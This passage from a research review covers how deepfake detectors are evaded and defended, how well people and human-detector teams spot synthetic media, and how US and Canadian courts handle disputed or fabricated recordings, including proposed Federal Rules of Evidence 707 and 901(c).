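Guo and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 queries to the detector per image. In one experiment, the detector returned its score as well as its verdict, and the share of fakes that DE-FAKE missed rose from at most 5% to more than 20%. In another, it returned only the verdict, and the researchers kept adjusting each image until it was misclassified and as close as possible to the original. DE-FAKE misclassified fakes that looked almost unchanged.

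A limit on queries makes this much slower. The two commercial websites in the study allowed 100 uploads a day, so 10,000 queries for a single image would take 100 days. But both companies also sold access outside the website, and a forger can open several accounts. The limit helps most when the provider also watches for long runs of nearly identical files.

### The dilemma of public detectors

Anyone who downloads a detector has full access to it, and no detector in these experiments withstood an attacker with that access. Under medium-strength attacks, all seven detectors tested by Eddoubi and colleagues had AUCs of 0.05 or less. In Guo and colleagues' tests, changes of at most 1% of the brightness range made every detector, including the watermark readers that had resisted most other attacks, miss all the fakes. Changes of at most 0.5% made every detector flag all the genuine images.

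A forger can therefore check a fake against a public detector in private, as often as needed. A public detector can also help people who have no interest in evasion to build generators that evade it. Leibowicz and colleagues note that a GAN is already trained to fool a second network, so a researcher who wants more realistic output can use published detectors as that network. Changes that fool one detector can also fool others, so publishing several detectors weakens some private ones.

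Leibowicz and colleagues describe five levels of access to a detector. A developer can publish the trained detector, let anyone submit files to it, publish only its design without the trained parameters, give vetted users a limited number of queries, or keep it private. The researchers recommend a middle course, reserving the strongest detectors for the most consequential files and giving weaker ones to vetted journalists and civil-society groups. They also warn that acting on a detector's verdict reveals it. A platform that removes a fake at once shows the uploader that the detector caught it, while delaying the response or counting fakes privately reveals less.

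These recommendations came from workshops with ten experts, and nobody has tested them as a policy. In the experiments, secrecy made a large difference for AIDE and little for OmniAID, and a developer can't tell how much secrecy will help without attacking the detector. Even when secrecy works, it prevents outsiders from measuring the detector's error rates and leaves fewer researchers able to improve it.

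### Training on altered examples, and other defenses

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered files to a detector's training data. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested it on five face-forgery detectors and three types of attack. They trained the detectors on FaceForensics++, with altered images making up a fifth of the data, and tested them on that collection and on another, Celeb-DF-v2. The attacker worked with either the same detector design as the defender or a different one. This table shows the share of altered images that the detectors got wrong, for the most varied training mixture:

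| Images tested | Attacker's detector | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collection | Same design | 85.7% | 5.2% |
| Familiar collection | Different design | 68.7% | 6.2% |
| Unfamiliar collection | Same design | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| Unfamiliar collection | Different design | 55.8% | 57.0% |

The gain was very large on familiar faces and disappeared on unfamiliar ones. Some of the errors on the unfamiliar collection would have happened anyway, because the detectors' AUC there was only 0.80 before anyone altered an image. But some kinds of training made detection worse. Training on just one simple type of attack raised the error rate on the unfamiliar collection from 53% to 66%.

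Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.943 on the familiar collection and rose from 0.798 to 0.829 on the other. The larger drawbacks are the computing time, which led Guo and colleagues to leave adversarial training out of their benchmark, and the need to anticipate the attack. When Serrano and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training, the detectors misclassified 30% to 40% of the images altered by that attack, even on the familiar collection.

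The 5.2% is also optimistic because the researchers made all the altered images using the detectors as they were before adversarial training. A forger with full access would attack the retrained detectors, and the study doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

Farid already favored combining several detectors in 2004. Eddoubi and colleagues' results support this against a forger who prepares for one kind of detector, since changes aimed at CLIP-based detectors hardly affected the two conventional networks. But their results also show that a forger can prepare for several kinds at once. Flagging a file whenever any detector does also increases false positives. Two detectors with independent errors and a 1% false-positive rate each would together flag about 2% of genuine files.

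Making part of the detector random is an easier way to limit what the forger knows. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018), the defender picks a secret random subset of the measurements a detector could use. Because the forger doesn't know the subset, they have to attack the full set, and their changes often fail against the subset. The paper reports better security with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but it tested only two kinds of ordinary editing.

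Carlini and Farid argue that a forger who adapts to a known detector has the advantage over hours or days, but that over months or years the defender learns the forger's methods and can recheck old files. Waiting therefore helps an archive or a slow investigation, but it is little use to a platform where most people see a post within hours.

### Detection as a game

Each defense so far can prompt a new attack, which prompts another defense. The signal-processing researchers Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi asked where such a contest ends. In their model, the defender must decide whether a file came from a genuine source while keeping false positives very rare. The forger can alter a file from another source, but only up to a fixed amount. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

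The defender's best strategy is to measure how far the file's statistics are from those of genuine files and reject anything beyond a set distance. The forger's best strategy is to move those statistics as close to genuine as the permitted amount of change allows. The outcome depends on whether that amount exceeds a boundary that Barni and Tondi call the security margin.

Suppose each pixel has one of two adjacent brightness levels, and the lighter level makes up 40% of pixels in genuine images and 60% in a generator's images. A forger allowed to change more than a fifth of the pixels can match the genuine share exactly, so nearly every fake passes. If the limit is below a fifth, the lighter share stays above 40%, and the defender catches nearly every fake given enough pixels.

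At this equilibrium, the defender loses nothing by publishing the test, because the same test is best whatever the forger does. The forger likewise gains nothing from keeping the method secret. The outcome depends on how much the generator's output differs from genuine files and how much a fake can be altered before it stops serving its purpose. A blurry phone clip of an explosion can be altered a lot, so it should be harder to protect against than a forged document or a studio portrait, which can be altered only a little.

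The model is far simpler than a real image. It treats the file as a long run of independent samples, and the defender looks only at how often each value occurs. Nobody has worked out the security margin for photographs. Still, trained detectors fail after changes of one brightness step, which suggests that they fall well short of the best possible test and that some of their weakness can be fixed.

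Later versions give the attacker more options. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) covers a defender who knows genuine files only through examples. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) lets the forger plant false examples among them and calculates what share of false examples makes reliable detection impossible. This is a concern for companies that keep retraining on files from the internet. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) covers an attacker who also alters genuine files, as Carlini and Farid did when they made photographs look fake.

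### Evasion outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a case in which somebody computed changes to a fake and got it past a working detector in public. The forgers in Leibowicz and colleagues' paper are fictional. Carlini and Farid's real example is a 17-year-old who invented a congressional candidate, Andrew Walz, and gave him a generated face. Twitter verified the candidate's account. The detector that Carlini and Farid targeted would have rated the picture 87% likely to be fake, but nothing suggests that the student had to get past a detector.

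The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that evasion is rare. A fake that fools a detector is recorded as genuine, and the evasion is discovered only if somebody exposes the fake in another way and then examines it for changes made to fool the detector. Collections of circulating fakes, such as Deepfake-Eval-2024, record whether a file is fake but would not normally record whether its maker tried to evade detection.

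Most forgers also have little reason to evade detectors deliberately, because detectors already miss so many fakes that were not modified to fool them. Even the best commercial image system on Deepfake-Eval-2024 missed 29% of fakes, so a forger who could upload different images would need three or four attempts on average to get one through. Deliberate evasion is more likely where a detector blocks access to something valuable and the forger has only a few tries, as in a bank's identity check. It should become more common as detectors improve.

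## How well people detect synthetic media, alone and with a detector

The Partnership on AI advised using detectors to choose which files people review. That only helps if the reviewers can tell which of those files are fake.

Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, provide a baseline from 2022. They preregistered the study, meaning that they filed the design and analysis plan before collecting data, and surveyed 3,002 people in three countries. Each person rated portraits, speech clips or short news texts. AI had made half of the items, but participants didn't know the proportion. Their average accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, was:

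| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| Speech | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Text | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

Only the score for German speech was well above guessing, and that may reflect a poor voice model, since the researchers thought those samples sounded robotic. In every country, people tended to call everything human. Americans called 74% of the genuine portraits and 78% of the synthetic ones human, so when they judged a face to be synthetic, that was, if anything, slight evidence that it was real. The choice of portraits made the generator look better, because an earlier research team had removed those with obvious flaws.

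### Students and detectors on the videos of 2026

The benchmark in *DF26* has 271 genuine and 2,420 synthetic video clips, each showing one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Seven generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, made the synthetic clips from a description or the first frame of a genuine one. The researchers removed the sound, cut every clip to five seconds and rejected any with captions or logos. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then judged 30 clips per session, ten from DF26 and ten from each of two older face-forgery collections:

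| Collection | Fakes caught | Genuine clips called fake | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 2.2 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 2.6 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 3.0 |

The students did better than *DF26* suggests when it describes their 52.6% as near chance. Somebody who called 24% of clips fake at random would catch 24% of the fakes, while the students caught about half. Their judgments are still weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2.2.

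The best of nine detectors, a version of GenD, had an AUC of 0.697 on the same benchmark, compared with 0.899 on Celeb-DF++. Its equal error rate was 36%, the same as the average of the students' two error rates, so the students and the detector did about equally well.

However, students and detectors failed on different clips. The students caught only 25% of the clips that the generator LTX 2.3 made from a genuine first frame, about what they would catch if those clips looked exactly like real footage. Three detectors had AUCs of about 0.8 on the same clips. Students caught 77% of Grok Imagine's clips, but eight of the nine detectors had AUCs below 0.5 on them, meaning they tended to rate genuine clips as more suspicious. *Deepfake detection* (2020), which used 60 face-swap videos and 60 originals, also found that algorithms struggled with fakes that people found very easy to spot.

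Part of the detectors' problem was old training data. The researchers retrained GenD on clips of official statements, using fakes from one open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, then tested it on other kinds of scenes. Its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and its AUC on Grok Imagine rose from 0.67 to 0.97. But retraining on fakes from Wan 2.2 barely helped, and retraining on fakes from LTX 2.3 lowered the average.

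### Time, sound and warnings

The students saw five seconds of silent video per clip, which they could replay, and their median time for a correct answer was 6.5 seconds. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) showed 80 people clips with sound, in person, and asked them to explain their answers. The interviews lasted 62.5 hours and covered 2,400 judgments, or roughly a minute and a half per judgment. Participants with normal hearing were right 88.0% of the time and wrongly rejected 11.2% of the genuine clips. The fakes were face swaps, lip-syncs and cloned voices, which may be easier to catch than fully generated scenes, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference from the students' results came from time and sound. Sound clearly mattered when only the audio was fake, because deaf participants caught 41.2% of those clips, against 90.3% for hearing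 participants.

All of these people knew they were looking for fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) tested people who had no warning, and they were right 51% of the time, compared with 66% for warned viewers in an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues. The two studies used different videos, so the 15-point gap doesn't isolate the warning's effect. Still, people scrolling through a feed are probably worse at spotting fakes than the laboratory figures suggest.

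Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Researchers who study synthetic faces wrote in Child Mags that the most confident people made the most errors. Hiring people with a gift for faces, known as super-recognizers, might help only a little. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people, 36 of them super-recognizers. According to Dolan's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (2026), the super-recognizers were right only 57% of the time, about 7% better than the others.

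### People who see a detector's verdict

Groh and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on combining people with a detector. Participants judged a video, saw how likely the winning model from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge thought it was to be fake, and could then revise their answer. *Diverse Misinformation* lists the accuracy as 66% for people alone, 65% for the model alone and 73% for people who had seen the model's output, and concludes that people and the model work best together.

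That comparison seems to be wrong, because the 65% matches the model's score on Facebook's hidden clips. On the 54 videos in the experiment, the model was right 78% of the time, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzed the data. So the detector improved people's answers, but people who saw its output did worse than the detector alone. Misleading model outputs also pushed some participants toward wrong decisions, as *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) recounts.

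People can also lose accuracy by overruling a good model. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gave participants predictions from a model that was right 90% of the time. The participants were right only 76% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction. With a weak model's predictions, participants were right 57% of the time. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which human–AI teams tended to do better than either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

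Office politics may also affect how well analysts use a detector. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received recommendations from an AI that was 85% accurate, which was better than any of them did alone. Every worker improved with the AI, and some exceeded 85%. When others could see how much the workers relied on it, about a quarter fewer exceeded 85%. The experiment didn't involve synthetic media, but an analyst whose manager counts overruled flags has similar reasons to appear independent of the detector.

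On DF26, people and the best detector are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, so this is a case where combining their judgments should help most. *Beyond AI advice* favors collecting the two judgments independently and then merging them, rather than showing the person the model's answer, which could lead the person to copy the model's errors.

### Training viewers

Tips and examples improve detection only slightly. In *Warning* (2023), a study of synthetic speech, hearing labeled examples beforehand raised listeners' AUC only from 0.74 to 0.76. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) had people judge the same videos again after learning the right answers. Accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on another, and about a fifth of the judgments that were right the first time were wrong the second time. The improvement came mostly from catching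 more fakes, while the false-positive rate hardly changed.

Training on faces has worked better. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports two experiments with 283 super-recognizers and 381 other people. About five minutes of instruction on rendering errors helped both groups by similar amounts. Without training, the people who weren't super-recognizers did worse than chance. After training, the false-positive rates in the two groups were still 37% and 49%, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. The researchers tested people immediately after training, so the experiments don't show how long the gain lasts.

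Rendering errors also disappear as generators improve. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, trained people on overall impressions instead. Generators learn from millions of faces and produce ones close to the average, which tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real faces, and less distinctive, expressive and memorable. Participants practiced attending to these six qualities without being told how to use them. All 45 improved on faces they had not seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled, which implies that it began at about 50% or lower. A control group that took the test twice without training showed that retaking the test didn't explain the gain.

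An online replication took less than an hour, and MacLaurin, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports an accuracy gain of "nearly 30 per cent". The gain is roughly in line with the main study if that means percentage points, but much smaller if it means a percentage of the starting accuracy.

The training has so far worked on faces from the StyleGAN family of GANs, not on the output of current diffusion models. Dawel said in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that her team still had to find out whether it works for other generators, and was working on making the benefit last. Averageness may remain a useful cue for longer than a sixth finger, but a user can ask a generator for an asymmetrical, forgettable face. Judging by the title of *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices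 is not domain-general*, the skill is also unlikely to carry over to cloned voices.

### What examiners do differently

A trained examiner's advantage lies mainly in procedure. Lay viewers judge a clip by how it looks and sounds. An examiner measures things that are hard to see, such as the direction of the light on each face or the compression history of each region, and asks for the original file, the camera and earlier copies. An examiner can also report that the evidence is inconclusive, an option that most of these experiments didn't give participants.

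PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), summarizing a *New York Times* profile, reports that Hany Farid had begun to fail his own perception tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. He remained confident in his full investigations, but each one takes time, and he put the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he said. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports him saying that fakes now also evade tools he created.

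This is one expert's account, and none of the studies above measured how often full examinations reach wrong conclusions. But it does suggest that forensic experts given ten seconds per file couldn't use most of what they know.

### A queue of flagged files

On the platform in the base-rate example, WaveRep flags about 10,100 files a day, of which only 141 are fake. If reviewers judge the flagged files as well as the students judged DF26, they will label 74 of the fakes and 2,398 of the genuine files as fake. About 3% of the flags they confirm will be right, up from 1.4% of the detector's flags, and they will release 67 fakes that the detector had caught. This assumes that flagged files are no harder to judge than other files. The result is worse if whatever fooled the detector also fools people.

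Spending longer on each file might help, but it would take many more reviewers. Reviewing a day's flags takes about 20 hours at seven seconds per file and more than 250 hours, or about 33 full-time reviewers, at a minute and a half. One-hour examinations would need over 1,200 people. Reviewing only posts that are spreading fast would shorten the queue and might raise the share of fakes in it. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake, though much of that presumably deceives nobody.

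Because 98.6% of the flags in this queue are false, a reviewer with automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's verdict without checking it, would nearly always be wrong. Reviewers are at least as likely to develop the opposite habit of dismissing flags without looking, since nearly every dismissal would be correct. A manager who measured only accuracy would rate such a reviewer above colleagues who examined the flags and made more mistakes.

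Most of the experiments showed people equal numbers of fake and genuine items, so they are a poor guide to how reviewers in that position would perform. DF26's students weren't told the proportion, but their answers still clustered around half fake and half genuine. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets in visual searches, such as baggage screening, when targets are rare. Suppose the reviewers can tell fake from genuine as well as the students could, but become cautious enough to confirm only 1% of genuine files as fake. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for genuine and fake clips, they will catch about 6% of the fakes that reach them, or eight or nine a day, and wrongly confirm 100 genuine files a day.

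One remedy is to slip files of known origin into the queue. The reviewer then sees fakes more often and gets prompt feedback, and the manager can measure misses and false positives separately. The benefit may be modest, because feedback in *Fooling the Mind Twice* reduced misses but did not change false positives, and most of the files in this queue are false positives.

Pooling several people's judgments looks more promising. In *Warning*, single listeners had an AUC of about 0.74, and averaging many listeners' answers raised it to about 0.95. A detector tested outside its training conditions scored 0.25 on the same task. But each additional reviewer means another full review of every file, so pooling suits a few hundred consequential files a day better than ten thousand.

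## Synthetic media in court cases

Jurors judge a recording together, but in US federal courts a judge first decides whether they may see or hear it. Lawyers call this step authentication. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is what the party says it is, even if the judge isn't convinced. Testimony from a witness who was present or who recognizes the voice is normally enough. A party can also describe the system that made the recording and show that it works accurately, as prosecutors can do with wiretaps. The jury then decides whether to believe the recording.

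Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party offering expert testimony must show that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors for judging a method: whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether any standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive, though some state courts look mainly at general acceptance.

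Fake evidence can be easier to admit in court than the output of the detector that catches it. A jury can hear a cloned voice if a relative who was fooled by it testifies that it is real, but the judge must accept the detection program's method as scientifically sound before the jury can hear that the program flagged the clone.

### Detectors and the reliability test

Detectors do best on testing, since NIST's MediFor evaluations and the SAFE contests scored them on files the developers never received. But each test covers only one version of a detector, and companies keep retraining their detectors. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, reprinted an article warning that results can vary over time for this reason. An opposing expert who runs the same exhibit through the same product a year later may get a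 different score, unless somebody kept the old version.

The biggest problem is the error rate, because detectors have many measured error rates and a court needs the one for files like the exhibit. In a case about an Arabic phone call, an expert who quoted the SAFE speech winner's overall false-positive rate of 5% would give the court the wrong number, because the rate on Arabic speech was about 55%.

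Nobody can fully explain a machine-learning system's output, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) suggests that the party offering it could show how the developers trained the system and use validation studies to establish a low error rate. Existing studies might establish a low error rate for some images, because the best commercial image system on Deepfake-Eval-2024 wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine files, but they don't for video, where the figure was about 21%.

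Researchers publish and review academic detectors, but there is much less public evidence for the commercial products that experts are more likely to buy. Nobody has set a standard threshold for calling a file fake. On general acceptance, the law review article *Deepfakes in Court* describes detection technologies as unreliable and biased. Older methods, such as checking compression history, are easier to defend because an examiner can show the jury the trace and discuss innocent explanations for it, which is usually not possible with a program that reports "86% fake."

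A lawyer can also have a recording run through several detectors and present only the result that helps the case. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings and their errors are independent, at least one will flag about 40% of genuine recordings. Real detectors share some errors, so the true figure is probably lower, but a court should still ask how many detectors the expert ran.

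### Fabricated recordings

The best-known case is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute in which the plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted videos of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face hardly moved and that her mannerisms seemed to repeat, according to CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*. The judge also had a genuine video of the same person, in which her accent, pauses and expressions were very different. In the suspect videos, the lips didn't match the words. In another exhibit, a man appeared in color against the black-and-white background of a doorbell camera image. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' explanation required features introduced with the iPhone 15.

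The judge dismissed the whole case in 2025 as a sanction. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, funding and expertise to examine them. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, thought the video appeared to be "one of the worst deepfakes ever". *Mendones* shows that an attentive judge with a genuine recording for comparison can catch a crude fake, but it provides little evidence about whether judges can catch good ones.

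In a more troubling case in a Texas federal court, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, and the government obtained an indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The details came out in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI produced the evidence, and that the public record doesn't credit a forensic examination with exposing it.

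In New Hampshire, prosecutors faced the reverse problem of having to prove a deepfake crime. In 2026 a jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap as Canada weighs AI-era legal* (Sandle, 2026) presents the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated. That may be right, but jurors don't give reasons for an acquittal. They may have doubted that the material was synthetic, that the defendant was responsible for it, or another part of the charge.

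A detector alone could seldom settle a court case over synthetic media. The best commercial video system on Deepfake-Eval-2024 had a likelihood ratio of about 4, so its flag would raise a juror's confidence that a video was fake from 50% to about 80%, well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Recordings that a party called fake

Claims that a recording is fake are turning up in civil and criminal cases. The committee's papers describe the four US cases below, and *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the Canadian one.

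| Case | Claim | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|
| *DeMissie v. Ford* (federal court, Nevada, 2026) | Somebody had inserted speech into police and casino footage | Sworn statements from the police and the casino's owner, a forensic analyst's report and the judge's own viewing |
| *State v. Amyda* (Iowa, 2026) | A video of sexual abuse was AI-generated | Circumstantial evidence for the video and none for the claim |
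| *Burnley v. Valentin* (federal court, Virginia, 2026) | A recorded phone call was a deepfake | A witness who knew the defendant's voice |
| *United States v. Martinez* (federal court, California, 2026) | Wiretap recordings were altered or AI-generated | The judge refused an inspection of the equipment and left the argument for the jury |
| *R. v. Medow* (Ontario, 2025) | Police body-camera footage was manipulated | No evidence for the claim |

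None of these decisions, as described, rested on a detector's score. In *DeMissie*, the plaintiff relied on a 2.44-second jolt in the footage. The other side answered with evidence about the files' history, which the plaintiff did not rebut. Capra notes how much effort it took to dismiss the claim.

*Burnley* is the weakest of the five decisions. Capra objects that a good voice clone can fool people who know the speaker, so recognizing the voice can't rule out a clone. The recording may well be genuine, but the court would have accepted a good fake for the same reason.

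New York's highest court ruled the other way in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family court case involving videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The court held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The majority noted that someone who had possessed them had technical skills. It gave little weight to the match between the furniture in the videos and the real room, because deepfakes often include real details.

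That reasoning has merit, since a generator can start from a photograph of the room. But the dissenting judges objected that there was no evidence of fabrication, and that any litigant could now allege a deepfake and force the other side to hire an expert. Nobody showed that the videos were fake, and if they are genuine, general doubt about video kept real evidence of child abuse out of the case.

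### The Canadian voting tool

The computer scientist and lawyer Maura Grossman co-directs a Canadian project to build a free, open-source detection tool for courts. The federal government's AI safety program funds the two-year project, which is near its halfway point. The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026) reports that the tool runs several leading algorithms and combines their results by vote to decide whether a file is AI-generated. Grossman has tried it in two real-life situations, and both times the results conflicted too much to be helpful.

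A majority vote among several detectors should be more accurate than a single detector. The best commercial video system on Deepfake-Eval-2024 had a detection rate of 77% and a false-positive rate of 21%. If five detectors each performed that well and their errors were independent, a majority vote would catch 92% of fakes and wrongly flag 7% of genuine files, raising the likelihood ratio from about 4 to about 14. The vote would still split three to two on roughly three files in ten, so two unhelpful results in a row could be bad luck. Two trials are also far too few to measure the tool's accuracy.

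Grossman explains that evidence rarely arrives as an original file. A platform compresses an image and strips its metadata, people email it to one another, and the original is probably gone by the time of a lawsuit three years later. This fits the experiments in which re-encoding removed the traces that detectors use. It also means the detectors' errors won't be independent, because the same missing trace weakens several detectors.

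A split vote is better than a confident wrong answer, and a court could treat it as inconclusive. But a tool that is inconclusive on most disputed exhibits gives a judge little help. Grossman says that the team never saw the tool as a complete answer and that a person will still have to testify. The team plans to consult police and policymakers next.

### The proposed federal rules

Rule 707, one of two proposals the Advisory Committee has worked on, would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. The draft quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* would let a court admit such evidence only if it meets the requirements of Rule 702, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. A detector's score would presumably fall under this rule if a party offered the printout without an expert.

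A federal defender argues in a letter in the committee's papers that Rule 702 applies only when a witness gives an expert opinion, so it may not cover a machine's conclusion offered without one. The defender adds that a person who merely ran a program can't explain under cross-examination how it weighed its inputs. The letter responds to the Justice Department, which holds that existing rules already address the problem and cast the only vote against releasing the draft for comment. The department's letter predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The defender has the better argument on detectors, because a police officer could easily run a commercial product without knowing its error rate on the exhibit in question.

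Rule 901(c) would deal with suspected deepfakes in two steps. A party that calls an item AI-fabricated would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, and a witness who recognizes a voice in it would not ordinarily be enough. If the judge admitted the item, the challenger could still attack it in front of the jury.

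The first step would discourage baseless claims, and the second would keep out more fakes than Rule 901 does now. Capra also argues for acting early, since even if the committee had released a rule for comment in spring 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028.

He adds that judges should be better than jurors at sorting out such disputes because they see them repeatedly. The evidence is against this when judges have only the recording to go on. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tested 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, on 28 images, videos, sound clips and texts. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that participants did slightly worse than chance overall and that legal training gave no advantage. The stronger reason to involve judges is that they can demand the original file and hear experts before the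 jury sees anything.

Opponents of Rule 901(c) say courts are coping without it. In *Amyda*, the Iowa court rejected an unsupported claim much as the draft would require. The law professor Ed Cheng argues that jurors will learn to trust recordings less and rely more on who presents them. Capra answers that many jurors could be fooled while they learn, and that general distrust doesn't help anyone tell a real video from a fake one. In a survey of federal judges, 55% of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge wanted new rules, but only five of the 15 who had faced one did.

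Much would depend on what counts as enough evidence at the first step. Brinsa lists the signs that Capra has proposed naming in the rule's official commentary:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artifacts
- the lack of an original file
- gaps in the record of who held the item
- audio or synchronization glitches
- the offering party's known use of generative AI
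- independent evidence that contradicts the item

The list doesn't include a detector's score. Several of the signs on it are also common in genuine recordings, because messaging apps can strip a video's metadata and add compression artifacts. If a judge accepted either missing metadata or compression artifacts alone as grounds for a challenge, a party could challenge almost any shared clip.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put off both proposals. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommends no action on Rule 707 for now and promises more study of deepfakes. The committee's next meeting, in Boston on October 15, opened with a panel of experts. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she doesn't expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. She added that each company has its own watermarking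 system, so there is no universal check. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic media, and that this output takes little money or time to make.

Most of the experiments on people support Norder's point. Anderson's is a prediction, and it goes further than the evidence supports, because some commercial detectors still catch most fake images. Both speakers have worked on systems that label AI media or record its origin, so they have relevant expertise and also a professional interest in these alternatives to detection.

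The proposals now look unlikely to advance soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit wrongdoers get from public doubt about recordings. Someone caught on a genuine video can call it a deepfake, and the claim becomes more believable as people learn what generators can do.

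The most direct experimental evidence comes from politics. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal story fake gained support when participants had read the story, but gained little when participants had watched it on video. These experiments predate current video generators, so video may be easier to deny now.

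Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's results point that way, because their participants were too ready to dismiss genuine video as fabricated. They were also too ready to accept synthetic images and audio. But participants knew that some items were AI-generated, had nothing at stake and heard no witnesses. An experiment with mock jurors who hear a lawyer call a genuine video fake would be closer to a trial.

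Lawyers already suggest that videos used against their clients are fake. According to Mitchell, defense counsel at a trial over the January 6 attack on the US Capitol asked an FBI agent whether a video of the defendant might be AI-manipulated. The judge allowed the questions even though counsel could not support the suggestion. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a federal judge threw out a judgment for the defendant because defense counsel had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

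The commentary to Rule 901(c) relies on judges' existing powers to counter this tactic. Judges can exclude general demonstrations of how easy faking is, and they can stop lawyers from arguing without evidence. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance, as Lee describes it, judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, but they should not dismiss it out of hand either.

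Detectors do little to help the owner of a genuine recording show that it is real, because passing one lowers suspicion only modestly, and the other side could reply that the best fakes also pass.

### How often courts see fakes

The only systematic count comes from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, which surveyed federal judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake in 2024 or 2025. Ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

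The survey counts challenges, and a challenged item isn't necessarily fake. The researchers could trace four of the cases. One involved a zoomed-in clip of genuine footage, and in another the expert report arrived too late for the court to use. The survey also misses every fake that nobody questioned. Only 45% of the judges replied, and those who had faced a challenge may have been more likely to reply.

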